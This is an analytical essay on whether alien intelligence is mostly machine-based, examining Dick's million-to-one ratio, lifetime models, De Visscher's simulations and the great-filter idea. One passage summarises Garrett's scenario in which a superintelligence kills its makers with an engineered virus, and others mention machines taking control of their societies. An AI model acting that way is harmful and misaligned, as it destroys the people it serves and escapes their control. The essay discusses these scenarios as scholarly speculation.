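# Would alien intelligence be machine-based, and would competition favour machines over biological minds?

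## What is claimed about alien intelligence, and where the claims came from

Postbiological intelligence runs on built hardware and descends from a biological species, either by design or by gradual replacement. Nobody has observed alien intelligence of any kind, but since the 1960s some astronomers and philosophers have argued that most advanced alien intelligence, if it exists, is postbiological. The argument matters for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because astronomers have mostly pointed their radio and optical telescopes at places where creatures like us could live.

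Three claims often appear together in this literature. The prevalence claim is that most advanced intelligence in the universe is artificial. The selection claim is that competition favours artificial minds over biological ones. The scruples claim is that competition removes the moral restraints that machines inherit from their biological makers. A scruple is a restraint that an agent keeps for moral reasons even when breaking it would bring more resources, power or descendants. For example, a machine that could double its territory by sterilising an inhabited planet has a scruple if it refrains because killing is wrong, but not if it refrains only because it would lose too much in the war.

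None of these claims implies another. Suppose that every technological species builds one caretaker machine and then dies out for unrelated reasons, and that each machine sits quietly for a billion years. At almost any date, most advanced intelligence would be artificial, though no machine would ever have competed with anybody. The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio take a similar view in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They expect electronic minds to far outlast organic ones, and they deny that natural selection will shape these electronic minds.

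The selection claim could also be true while the prevalence claim is false. Machines might displace their makers wherever they exist and still be rare, because few species build them. Robert Freitas, in *Xenology* (1979), lists cultural taboos, mineral shortages and biological obstacles that could slow or prevent machine evolution on a given world. Machines might also outcompete biological minds without losing their scruples. They could win because they tolerate vacuum and radiation, and still refuse to kill as firmly as their makers did. Or competition with each other might strip machines of every scruple, and they might still be outcompeted by their biological neighbours because those neighbours own the factories.

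Competition can occur without natural selection, which requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits. A type's fitness is its expected success at leaving copies of itself in a given environment. For example, if two types of self-copying spacecraft start out equally common, and one triples its numbers each century while the other doubles, the faster type will outnumber the slower by (3/2)^10, or about 58 to one, after ten centuries. This lead builds up only if the copies resemble their parents. By contrast, a single machine that outwits its makers, takes over and never copies itself would win a competition without any natural selection among machines.

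### Biological, hybrid and postbiological minds

The usual terms for this subject come from the historian of astronomy Steven Dick. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) defines a postbiological universe as one in which the majority of intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood, "in proportion to its longevity". This definition allows for some biological minds, such as humans. He sorts civilizations into biological, hybrid and postbiological stages and ties each stage to the civilization's age.

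Biological intelligence runs on living tissue. A hybrid thinks with both tissue and built hardware; a cyborg with a substantial part of its memory or reasoning in electronics would be an example. Rees, in The Conversation, suggests that humans may pass through such a stage, with genetic modification and implants, on the way to fully artificial minds. A diagram in Garrett (2021), *Expanding World Views*, of where and when intelligence might arise instead shows biological and machine hosts coexisting, and adds non-biological hosts with no connection to either. A mind in one of these unconnected hosts would have no biological ancestor or designer, so it would fall outside the definition of postbiological intelligence.

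An uploaded brain is the first case that is hard to classify. The inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined, in Dick's summary, that people would willingly have their brains scanned and then live on as software. Such a mind runs on built hardware and descends from a biological species, so it is postbiological, even if it remembers a childhood. This matters for the other two claims. A galaxy full of uploads would confirm the prevalence claim, but the uploads would be psychologically much like their biological ancestors and would start out with the same scruples. If the brain is replaced piece by piece, the person is a hybrid until living tissue no longer does any of the thinking.

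A species could use genetic engineering to give its descendants brains ten times as capable, with every gene chosen in a laboratory. Those brains would be artificial in one ordinary sense of the word, and Dick places genetically engineered humans in the transition zone alongside cyborgs. But the brains would still run on cells, so they would be biological if hardware is the test. That seems the better test, because most arguments for machine dominance rest on the inability of tissue to survive in a vacuum or grow past the limits set by chemistry and metabolism, and an engineered brain would still be subject to those limits.

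In another scenario, a biological society stays at home and sends out intelligent probes. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization would settle the galaxy with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material (also called von Neumann machines). Dick notes that Tipler gave these probes roughly human intelligence but kept them under the control of a biological species. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, goes further and makes the probe an artificial general intelligence with which its makers have to cooperate. No single label fits such a civilization, because its makers are biological and its probes are machines. If the makers die while the probes carry on, it becomes postbiological without anyone having chosen that. Whether it supports the prevalence claim before then depends on what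 one counts.

### What to count

Most discussions start from the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable technological civilizations a galaxy holds:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of planets per system with an environment fit for life. The fractions fl, fi and fc are the shares of those planets on which life appears, then intelligence, then technology. L is the lifetime of a technological civilization. If the first six factors multiply to 0.01 a year, a value that the radio astronomer Michael Garrett reaches with optimistic assumptions about biology, then N is L divided by 100, and a lifetime of 200 years gives two civilizations in the galaxy. Astronomers know least about L, which is also the factor that machines could change. Rees argues that an organic civilization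 may last millennia at most while its electronic descendants continue for billions of years, so most civilizations would be artificial.

But N is a number of civilizations, and a civilization is a strange unit. Rees himself points out that an alien "civilization" might be one integrated mind. An invented galaxy could have 90 machine civilizations, each a single mind, and 10 biological ones of ten billion people each. In this example, each machine civilization uses ten times as much energy as a biological one, while each biological civilization is a hundred times brighter in radio than a machine one.

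| Unit of counting | Machine total | Biological total | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations | 90 | 10 | Machine, 90% |
| Individual minds | 90 | 100 billion | Biological, nearly 100% |
| Energy use | 900 units | 10 units | Machine, 99% |
| Chance of first radio detection | 90 units | 10,000 units | Biological, 99% |

The last row is based on the fact that apparent brightness falls with the square of distance. A source a hundred times as bright is therefore visible ten times as far away, which covers a thousand times the volume of space.

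Other assumptions reverse the results in these rows. Machine civilizations might run vast numbers of separate minds. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) argues that if machine intelligences commonly outlast their creators or spread into new niches, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe may well be artificial. A civilization's reach also doesn't show where its thinking happens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a computational civilization that concentrates most of its activity in efficient surroundings near home and uses few resources to send probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars. It would rank as large by the number of star systems visited, but very small by the energy it used away from home.

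Which civilizations a telescope would find first is a separate question, and models disagree on it. *Contact Inequality* (2020) starts from the fact that a civilization that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist when somebody looks. In its model, the mean age of detected civilizations is twice that of the whole population. If machine civilizations are the old ones, a search should find disproportionately many of them.

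Garrett's more recent paper, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), points the opposite way. It treats a civilization's technology as growing exponentially at a constant rate α, and assumes that we can detect the civilization only while its technology is between a lower and an upper level. The detectable period is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two levels, divided by α. With a millionfold ratio, the logarithm is about 14. A civilization whose technology doubles every century is detectable for some 2,000 years, and one whose technology doubles every five years for about 100. A self-improving machine civilization whose technology doubles every year would be detectable for only 20 years. So if such machine civilizations and biological ones whose technology doubles every century arose equally often, surveys would detect the biological ones a hundred times as often. Garrett allows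 that plateaus in growth, or old beacons left running, would lengthen the detectable period.

Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, doubts that the first civilization we detect would be typical. Fewer than one star in a hundred is an evolved giant, but giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye because they are so bright. He calculates that if civilizations are "loud" for a millionth of the time on average, the loud phase dominates first detections once it is more than ten thousand times as bright as the quiet one. One confirmed signal, whether from machines or biological beings, would therefore be weak evidence about what most civilizations are like. Dick's estimate that only one civilization in a million is biological refers to the number of civilizations, and the prevalence claim is usually best read that way.

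### The Fermi question

Over lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, after a colleague mentioned a New Yorker cartoon about aliens. People still disagree about exactly what he meant, but the Fermi question is usually taken to be why we see no sign of alien civilizations when they have had so much time to spread. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in a million years. Allowing for stops, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler estimated that colonising the galaxy would take a few million years, a small fraction of the age of its oldest stars, which are more than ten billion years old.

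*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* suggests in a footnote that the puzzle should properly be called the Tsiolkovsky-Fermi-Viewing-Hart-Tipler paradox, after the several people who deserve credit for it. Tipler introduced machines to the argument. As the biologist Leonard Ornstein recounts in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), Tipler replaced Hart's humanoid colonists with von Neumann machines because humanoids are fragile and expensive to keep alive, and concluded that the galaxy would be so full of these machines that we could not have missed them. Anyone who thinks machines are better suited to space than animals are has to address this version of the puzzle.

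### From Butler to Rees

The idea that machines might succeed us is older than the computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, then in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler, in *Canterbury Pieces*, proposes that usefulness to humans has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, and that machines will in time hold supremacy over the world. This is nearly the whole selection claim, with human buyers doing the selecting. Butler's view of machine morals is the opposite of the scruples claim. His machines are free of jealousy and avarice, surpass us in self-control, and treat us about as well as we treat our horses and dogs. He attributes part of that kindness to self-interest, because the machines need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. The letter ends by calling, in a serious tone,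 for the destruction of every machine. Two years later he argued in the same paper that machines are better regarded as extra limbs of the human body, which would make all of us part machine.

The time scale of these claims comes from Olaf Stapledon, whose novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937) follow minds and cultures as they evolve over the life of the cosmos. Dick calls thinking about culture over billions of years "Stapledonian".

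The scientific version begins with *Intelligence in the Universe*, which Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway published in 1966. They thought a digital computer could think in every sense of the word, provided someone first made the definition explicit, a line Arthur C. Clarke quoted with some amusement in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). MacGowan's criteria for intelligence, as reported in *Xenology*, begin with sensory input and memory, neither of which requires living tissue. Without appealing to natural selection, MacGowan and Ordway concluded that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect the automata to control it, unless it keeps them distinctly less intelligent than itself and also regularly destroys them or wipes their memories.

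Hardly anyone took it up. In the same year Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published a much more influential book on intelligent life in the universe. Its last chapter dealt with artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations, but Dick judged that the treatment was too general and was overlooked among chapters that assumed biological aliens. SETI researchers kept that assumption for the next forty years.

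The idea survived outside the mainstream. An essay in Time magazine, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, gives a short version of the prevalence argument. It says that our successors will probably be made of silicon and will take about a million years to evolve, and that most planets are billions of years older than ours. *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* (1977), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that aliens would think much as we do, because similar problems call for similar methods, but might want vastly different things. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, in which our artificial offspring usurp us. He was writing about Earth, and he expected us to be proud of our successors. He compared the change to the moment when DNA or RNA may have taken over from some more primitive carrier of heredity, such as clay.

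The physicist Paul Davies and the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak raised the possibility of machine aliens in the 1990s, and Dick then developed it into a full argument. He holds the prevalence claim outright and a form of the selection claim, since he thinks a society that declines to improve its intelligence puts itself in danger. He takes no position on the morals of machines. He mentions both Isaac Asimov's well-behaved robots and Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, fictional machines that roam space destroying life, and remarks that dark purposes could come from the makers' programming or from the machines' own evolution. The remark about evolution is the closest he comes to the scruples claim.

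Most later writers have taken up only the prevalence claim. The philosopher Susan Schneider defends it, and Garrett calls it reasonable to assume that any existing aliens have already made the transition. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), the report of a meeting at MIT in June 2025, restates Dick's case as background to a search for star-sized computers. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) makes the weaker claim that intelligence need not be biological in origin. Rees and Livio accept the prevalence claim but reject the selection claim. They write that evolution after biology "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", and that the machines may lead quiet, contemplative lives. Writing alone, however, Rees allows that machine aliens could be expansionist, and adds that most people who have thought about the long-term future of civilizations seem to expect it.

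## The argument from the age and lifetime of civilizations

Dick's case for a postbiological universe has three premises: alien civilizations could be billions of years old, technological civilizations last more than a century and probably much longer, and long-lived societies replace their biological minds with artificial ones. He bases the third premise on the Intelligence Principle, his view that a society improves its intelligence whenever it can. When he estimates that only one civilization in a million is biological, he assumes this replacement happens and derives the figure from ages and lifetimes alone.

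### How old civilizations could be and how long they might last

Dick estimates the maximum age of an alien intelligence, which he calls A, from the history of the stars. The universe is 13.7 billion years old, and he assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, after earlier stars had made enough heavy elements for rocky planets. Intelligence on Earth took roughly five billion years to evolve. At that pace, the first intelligence in the universe would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our own galaxy, where the oldest stars are 10 to 11 billion years old, Dick estimates that the first intelligence would have appeared four to five billion years ago.

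He compares this with three other estimates. Mario Livio got 3.7 billion years from the date at which stars were producing carbon fastest. Nikolai Kardashev got six to eight billion from cosmological models. Ray Norris got 1.7 billion, assuming that civilizations born five billion years ago are now dying with their stars. Dick concludes that A lies between 1.7 and 8 billion years. The lower figure doesn't belong in this range, because Norris was estimating the median age of civilizations, so half of them would be older. Dropping it would strengthen Dick's argument, but a slower pace of evolution would be a bigger problem for it. If intelligence usually took ten billion years to evolve, the oldest civilization anywhere would be about 2.5 billion years old, and the oldest in our galaxy would be at most a billion. Some aliens could still have an enormous head start on us.

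A civilization that began four billion years ago may have lasted only a few centuries, so Dick also needs a figure for the lifetime L. Ours, the only known case, has had radio for a little over 100 years, so L can be at least that long. Sagan and Drake usually guessed about a million years, and even some pessimists thought 10,000 not unlikely. Dick disputes the argument that civilizations always fall after a few thousand years. He says that particular civilizations have fallen, but human civilization as a whole has lasted five millennia, and he thinks some part of it would survive even a nuclear war.

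The remaining threat is natural disasters. An asteroid or comet large enough to make civilization collapse might strike every 300,000 years, and an extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs comes every few tens of millions of years. Dick therefore puts L between 100 years and tens of millions of years for civilizations that cannot overcome such catastrophes, with the upper figure assuming that they rebuild after the smaller impacts. A civilization that can deflect asteroids, or that has a self-sufficient settlement in space, might last billions of years, nearly as long as A. He admits that none of this is rigorous.

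### From radio to thinking machines

Seth Shostak argues that the biological stage is short because a species probably develops synthetic intelligence soon after it invents the technology for communication (*What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, 2009). Astronomers can't hear a civilization before it has radio, so if he is right, a search for biological aliens is, in his words, "chasing a very short-lived prey" (quoted in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*, 2010).

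His evidence is human history. In a talk that Michael Wall describes in *Electronic E.T.*, Shostak dated radio to about 1900 and the computer to 1945, and said it makes no difference whether strong artificial intelligence arrives by 2100, 2150 or 2250. If it arrives between 2045, Kurzweil's forecast, and 2250, the interval from radio to thinking machines is 145 to 350 years, a difference that hardly matters compared with a billion years.

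This is a sample of one species, and humans hadn't yet built a thinking machine when Shostak made his estimate. A bigger problem is that he measures the time until a society builds its first thinking machine, while Dick's ratio depends on the time until the society stops being biological. Shostak links the two by predicting that people will first connect machines to their bodies and later abandon the bodies, much as someone who had put an engine in a horse would eventually get rid of the horse and build a Maserati. But a society could invent thinking machines after 200 years, which would fit Shostak's interval, and then stay biological for the next ten million years while using the machines as tools.

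### One civilization in a million

Dick argues that civilizations are biological if L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, is under 100 years, may be hybrids between 100 and 1,000 years, and have "almost certainly" become postbiological beyond 1,000 years. He then compares a biological stage of about a thousand years with a postbiological stage of a billion years, and calculates that one civilization in a million is biological.

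Suppose the galaxy produces one new technological civilization every 1,000 years, and each spends 1,000 years as a biological society and the next billion as a machine one. At any moment, on average, one civilization is still biological and a million are machine civilizations, which made the change during the last billion years. If new civilizations arise a thousand times less often, both numbers shrink by a factor of a thousand and the ratio stays the same. Dick's ratio therefore doesn't depend on how common life is, which is unknown.

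Dick's ratio depends on machine civilizations lasting a billion years. Astronomy shows that civilizations could have started billions of years ago, and our own case shows that one can last a century, but neither shows that a machine civilization lasts a billion years. Dick gets that figure by letting L grow until it approaches A. If machines last ten million years, which is within the range he gives for civilizations that natural catastrophes can still destroy, the ratio falls to 10,000 to one, a hundred times smaller than the one he gives. Machines would still be a huge majority.

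### When some societies stay biological

Dick's calculation also assumes that every society that lasts goes over to machines. To see what happens otherwise, let p be the share of civilizations that go over. These are biological for T_b years and then exist as machines for T_m years. The remaining share, 1 − p, stays biological for its whole life of T_B years. If b civilizations arise each year, then at any moment there are on average b·p·T_m machine civilizations and b·p·T_b + b·(1 − p)·T_B biological ones. The birth rate b cancels:

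machine civilizations / biological civilizations = p·T_m / (p·T_b + (1 − p)·T_B)

With p = 1, T_b = 1,000 and T_m = 1 billion, the result is Dick's million to one. Suppose instead that half of all civilizations become machine-based after 1,000 years, that their machines last a million years, and that the societies that stay biological last ten million. The numerator is then 0.5 × 1,000,000, or 500,000, and the denominator is 500 + 5,000,000, so biological civilizations outnumber machine ones by about ten to one. The table adds three cases, with all times in years.

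| Share that goes over (p) | Biological stage before the change (T_b) | Life of machines (T_m) | Life of societies that stay biological (T_B) | Machine to biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion | none exist | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 99 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | none exist | 4 to 1 |

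In the second row, one society in a hundred stays biological and lasts as long as the machines do, which cuts the ratio from 1,000,000:1 to 99:1. Nearly all the biological civilizations in existence are then old ones that never changed, so the short biological stage that Shostak's argument relies on hardly matters. Even one such society in a million would halve the original ratio.

The third row is more favourable to the prevalence claim. Only one society in a hundred builds lasting machines, but machine civilizations still outnumber biological ones by 10,000 to one because all the other societies die out after 1,000 years. The claim therefore doesn't require most societies to build lasting machines. When T_b is small, machines are in the majority if p/(1 − p) is greater than T_B/T_m. The argument depends on machine civilizations lasting and on long-lived biological societies being rare.

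Dick's discussion of L gives little reason to expect the second of these. On his account, a civilization could survive for billions of years if it mastered natural catastrophes and established a presence in space. A biological society could do both. He excludes old biological societies only by assuming that any society that old would have improved itself until it was no longer biological.

T_m is also an average, so a few long-lived machine civilizations are enough to support his argument. If 999 in every thousand broke down within a century and the last ran for a billion years, their average lifetime would still be about a million years. With a biological stage of 1,000 years and no holdouts, machine civilizations would then outnumber biological ones by a thousand to one. Machine civilizations that founded independent colonies would raise the machine count further, though biological colonists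 would raise the biological count too.

The last row of the table uses a much tighter limit on lifetimes. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that if intelligent life is common, our lack of contact means that technological civilizations last at most 5,000 years. If a civilization spends 1,000 of those years as a biological society and 4,000 as machines, machine civilizations outnumber biological ones by only four to one. Rahvar and Rouhani call their figure an upper bound, not a prediction, and it doesn't rule out mach
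civilizations that last a billion years if intelligence is rare.

### Whether a first contact would be with an older civilization

In *Contact Inequality*, David Kipping, Adam Frank and Caleb Scharf make a related argument about which civilization we would find first. They assume that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, in which a civilization has the same chance of ending in any year however old it is, like a radioactive atom. This distribution fits the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record fairly well. With a mean lifetime of τ, the probability density of a lifetime L is (1/τ)·e^(−L/τ), so short lives are the most common. But since the chance of detection is proportional to L, the density for detected civilizations is (L/τ²)·e^(−L/τ), which has twice the mean. They compare this to an old forest, where perhaps one tree in a hundred reaches a thousand years, but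 a visitor might find that one standing tree in ten is that old because many shorter-lived trees have already died.

Nobody knows the mean lifetime τ, so they estimate it only from the fact that our own civilization has lasted this long. The result depends on the longest mean lifetime they allow. If that limit is more than about 2.7 times our civilization's present age, the first civilization we detect will probably be older than ours. If we count our age from the invention of radio, about a century ago, the threshold is only about 270 years.

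An older civilization is likely to be machine-based only if Shostak is right that societies switch to machine intelligence within a few centuries. This argument also adds nothing to Dick's million-to-one ratio, because a count of the civilizations that exist at one moment already includes more of the long-lived ones. Multiplying his ratio by a further factor for longevity would count the same effect twice.

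Wright (2021), in *SETI in 2020*, a review of the year's research, judged that the expectation of an older civilization holds even if most technological species don't last very long. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, found a plausible case in which it fails. A technosignature is any detectable sign of technology, and Lindy's law says that the longer a thing has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Balbi and Grimaldi point out that a transmitter needs energy for as long as it runs, so long-running ones should be less common than short-lived ones. They model lifetimes L between one year and a billion years with a power-law distribution proportional to L^(−α), in which a larger α makes long lifetimes rarer.

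Suppose that signals arise at a steady rate. Detection again multiplies the distribution by L, which turns L^(−α) into L^(1−α). The effect depends on α, which nobody has measured. If α is between 1 and 2, the detected signals are far longer-lived than most. If α is 3, the detected signals follow L^(−2), and 95% of them last less than 20 years. Among all signals, detected or not, 95% last less than about four and a half years. In that case detection still favours longer-lived signals, but there are so few very old ones that we would probably find a young one anyway.

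Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, argue that the lifetime of a signal is almost entirely separable from that of the society behind it. A biological society might build an automatic beacon in its fifth century, die out in its sixth, and leave the beacon running for a million years. Astronomers who detected it would have found a very old signal from a short-lived biological civilization.

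### De Visscher's simulation

Calculating the ratio above requires definite values for quantities that are uncertain by many powers of ten. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tries to deal with this by running the Drake equation hundreds of thousands of times with randomly drawn values. He uses two linked versions of the equation, one for biological intelligences and one for artificial ones. He draws most values from log-uniform distributions, which make every power of ten within a range equally likely.

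| Factor | Biological | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | the same |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | the same |
| Habitable planets per star | 0.1 to 1 | the same |
| Share of these on which life appears | median 0.13, often far lower | the same |
| Share of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | the same |
| Share that can communicate between stars | 0.01 to 1 | 0.0001 to 1 |
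| Lifetime in the base case | 100 to 10 billion years, median 1,000 | 100 to 10 billion years, median 1 million |

The range for artificial communicators is lower because a species has to take an extra step to build one. De Visscher assumes that this step is about as selective as learning to communicate between the stars. In a second scenario, he gives biological intelligences the same lifetimes as artificial ones. In a third, he makes biological intelligences short-lived again and gives artificial ones a median lifetime of 100 million years. For each run, he classifies the Milky Way as biological, artificial or empty.

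| Scenario | Median number of biological intelligences | Median number of artificial intelligences | Galaxy classed as biological | Classed as artificial | Classed as empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.46 | 0.68 | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Long-lived biology | 68 | 0.68 | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Long-lived machines | 0.46 | 103 | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

When De Visscher classifies the whole visible universe instead, it is classed as artificial in at least 99.5% of runs in all three scenarios. He considers this result very robust. It also holds when life is so rare that 95% of simulated galaxies are empty. In that test, artificial intelligence dominates 3.5% of all galaxies and biological intelligence dominates 1.5%.

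In the second scenario, the median number of biological intelligences is about a hundred times the median number of artificial ones, yet artificial intelligence dominates more of the galaxies. This is because De Visscher explicitly counts a galaxy as artificial whenever it holds more than one artificial intelligence, however many biological ones live there too. The 48% is the chance of finding at least one artificial intelligence in a galaxy.

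The opposite rule would call a galaxy biological whenever it held more than one biological intelligence. Under that rule, more than half of the simulated galaxies in the second scenario would be biological, since the median count is 68, and at most 27% would be artificial. The universe as a whole would almost certainly be biological too, because even in the base case over 99% of runs produce at least one biological intelligence somewhere in the visible universe. The 99.5% figure is therefore very little evidence of which kind of intelligence is more common. It means that at least one artificial intelligence probably exists in a space as large as the visible universe.

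De Visscher defends the rule by describing how an artificial intelligence would behave. A species sends out a self-replicating machine to find and prepare habitable planets. To do this, the machine has to survive, which requires it to become more intelligent. Because a stellar explosion could destroy everything within many light years, it spreads backup copies of itself over perhaps tens of thousands of light years and fills in the gaps later. It would therefore be nearly everywhere, while biological species stayed close to home. He calls this part of the paper speculative at best. If he is right, one artificial intelligence is enough to dominate a galaxy by territory, and the simulation adds only the probability that one exists. If he is wrong, the medians are a better guide. They show rough equality in the base case and a large biological majority when biological civilizations last as long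 as machines, as the general ratio implies when only a minority of societies make the transition to machines. Wright's review describes De Visscher as arguing that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones in the galaxy, but only the scenario with very long-lived machines clearly supports that claim about numbers.

### If artificial intelligence ends civilizations early

All of this assumes that machines outlast their makers. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests instead that artificial intelligence is a great filter, a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming an advanced, long-lasting civilization. He reasons that artificial intelligence is mostly a matter of computation and improves quickly, while settling other planets is slow and physically hard. A civilization would therefore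 develop superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy it. He estimates that L is typically 100 to 200 years. At his optimistic rate of one new civilization per century, only one or two would exist at a time.

Whether this contradicts the prevalence claim depends on what happens to the machines. Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups give artificial intelligence control of their weapons, a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys the biological and artificial civilizations together. This is plausible for early machines, which still depend on people for power and repairs. If a civilization spends 150 years without thinking machines and 50 years with them before such a war, the biological stage is three times as long, and machines are never in the majority. In the other, a superintelligence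 regards its makers as a nuisance and kills them, for instance with an engineered virus. The makers are gone after 200 years, but the machine survives because the virus doesn't harm computers.

Garrett concludes that both biological and postbiological civilizations may come to an end, but the virus scenario gives no reason for the machines to die. If they last a billion years, a galaxy with one new civilization per century would hold ten million machine civilizations alongside its two biological ones. Even if the machines survive only one disaster in a thousand, there would be 10,000 machine civilizations. The filter therefore defeats the prevalence claim only if it destroys nearly all the machines as well as their makers. Garrett says that a postbiological civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of any visible galaxy-wide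 civilization as a sign that such civilizations are very rare or don't exist. His case against surviving machines is therefore based on that absence rather than on the disasters he describes.

The filter also has to act early. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that if a civilization launches self-replicating probes before it meets its filter, the filter no longer explains why we see nobody, because the probes would carry on without their makers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts the critical moment slightly earlier, when artificial intelligence can run industry by itself. After that, it argues, it is hard to see why a civilization would not send out at least a few quiet probes.

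L is also ambiguous. Garrett defines it as the lifetime of a civilization that communicates by radio. A machine that stopped transmitting after 200 years and then thought in silence for a billion would have an L of 200 years, but would still count as a machine civilization for Dick's purposes. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, credits Carl Sagan with the idea of using the detectable period in place of L. Garrett's 2025 paper had already made that substitution in the Drake equation, where 100 to 200 years again gives one or two civilizations. The paper on the great filter gives the same number, but there the civilizations have destroyed themselves, while in the later papers they may be common, very old and mostly postbiological, and may have stopped using technology that we can detect.

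## Whether technological societies would go over to machine minds

Dick's ratio of a million machine civilizations to one biological one depends on the assumption that every society that lasts long enough goes over to machines. He bases this on his Intelligence Principle, under which "the central driving force of cultural evolution" is maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He concludes that any society able to increase its intelligence, whether through biotechnology, genetic engineering or artificial intelligence, "would do so, or fail to do so at its own peril".

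### Three claims inside the Intelligence Principle

This principle leads to a galaxy of machines only if three separate claims are true: societies want more intelligence, machines are the best way to get it, and a society that abstains endangers itself.

Dick's evidence that societies want greater intelligence is that people and societies everywhere try to increase their knowledge to gain an advantage. But he says he mainly means the intelligence of a species, which he ties to the size and structure of the brain, and in his account the human brain hasn't changed in 100,000 years. Throughout recorded history, then, people have acquired knowledge without any way to improve the brain itself, so we can't learn from history how many societies would have chosen to improve it. Societies have also passed up knowledge when they cared more about something else, as most did for centuries by keeping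 girls out of school.

Dick favours machines because the structure of the human brain limits what genetic engineering can do. He expects nanotechnology to help build artificial intelligence and space travel to spread it. Even if he is right, a society can own intelligent machines without its members becoming machines, just as astronomers use telescopes without replacing their eyes. If ten billion people build a machine a thousand times as clever as all of them together, and it does what they ask, their society has greatly increased its intelligence and is still biological. According to Dick, Tipler similarly expected machines to match or exceed human intelligence and improve our well-being without necessarily taking over.

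Dick's claim about peril is a claim about competition. He reasons from prehistory, when a bigger brain let *Homo sapiens* outcompete the other hominids, and expects the same to hold for cultures. This is a short version of the selection claim, so anyone who relies on it to show that most advanced intelligence is artificial has to defend the selection claim as well.

It also fails for a society without rivals. If one government rules a whole planet and forbids thinking machines, nobody at home can overtake it, and rivals elsewhere are far away. If 100 civilizations were spread evenly over a galactic disc 100,000 light years across, neighbours would be roughly 9,000 light years apart, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 90,000 years to get from one to the next. Natural disasters would still threaten the planet, but its inhabitants could deflect an asteroid with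 telescopes and rockets, without needing superhuman minds.

If a planet has several competing powers, the danger of going without machines gives each power a reason to build them, but not to replace its people with them. Two hostile states might both build the best machines they can and still keep their human generals. Competition would lead states to replace the generals only if a state that left its decisions to machines could beat one in which people had the final say.

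### Whether moral resistance would wear away

Dick acknowledges that he has little theory to work with. Social scientists have no widely accepted account of how culture evolves on Earth, and he doubts that even a good one would predict our own future, let alone that of aliens. In models in the tradition of Herbert Spencer, societies progress through fixed stages, which most social scientists find too simple. In Darwinian models, ideas and habits vary and spread. One of the more sophisticated of these, by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, uses mathematics from population genetics, but Dick notes that they don't claim it can make quantitative predictions yet. He therefore extrapolates from present trends, with some help from very general ideas about evolution.

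Dick also admits that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate how much moral objections could restrain technology. He calls the American controversy over abortion minor compared with the replacement of the human species, and notes that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama already wants governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections leave out cultural evolution and may lose their force over the longer term, "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself".

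Dick's reply is circular because it assumes that the principle will operate, when the objection is that moral resistance might stop it. Moral restraints also don't always weaken with time. Slavery made slaveholders rich and was legal in most of the world 250 years ago, but it is now illegal almost everywhere.

A better argument for his conclusion is that a long-lived society has many chances to change its mind. Suppose that every society starts with a ban on going over to machines, has a 1% chance of lifting it in any century, and cannot go back once it has gone over. After 1,000 years about 10% of societies have gone over, after 10,000 years 63%, and after 100,000 years all but one in 23,000. The average ban lasts 10,000 years, which would reduce Dick's ratio from a million to one to 100,000 to one. The delay barely weakens the prevalence claim, but it conflicts with Dick's view that societies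 past their first 1,000 years have almost certainly gone over. For 99% of them to do so in that time, the chance of lifting the ban would have to be about 37% per century.

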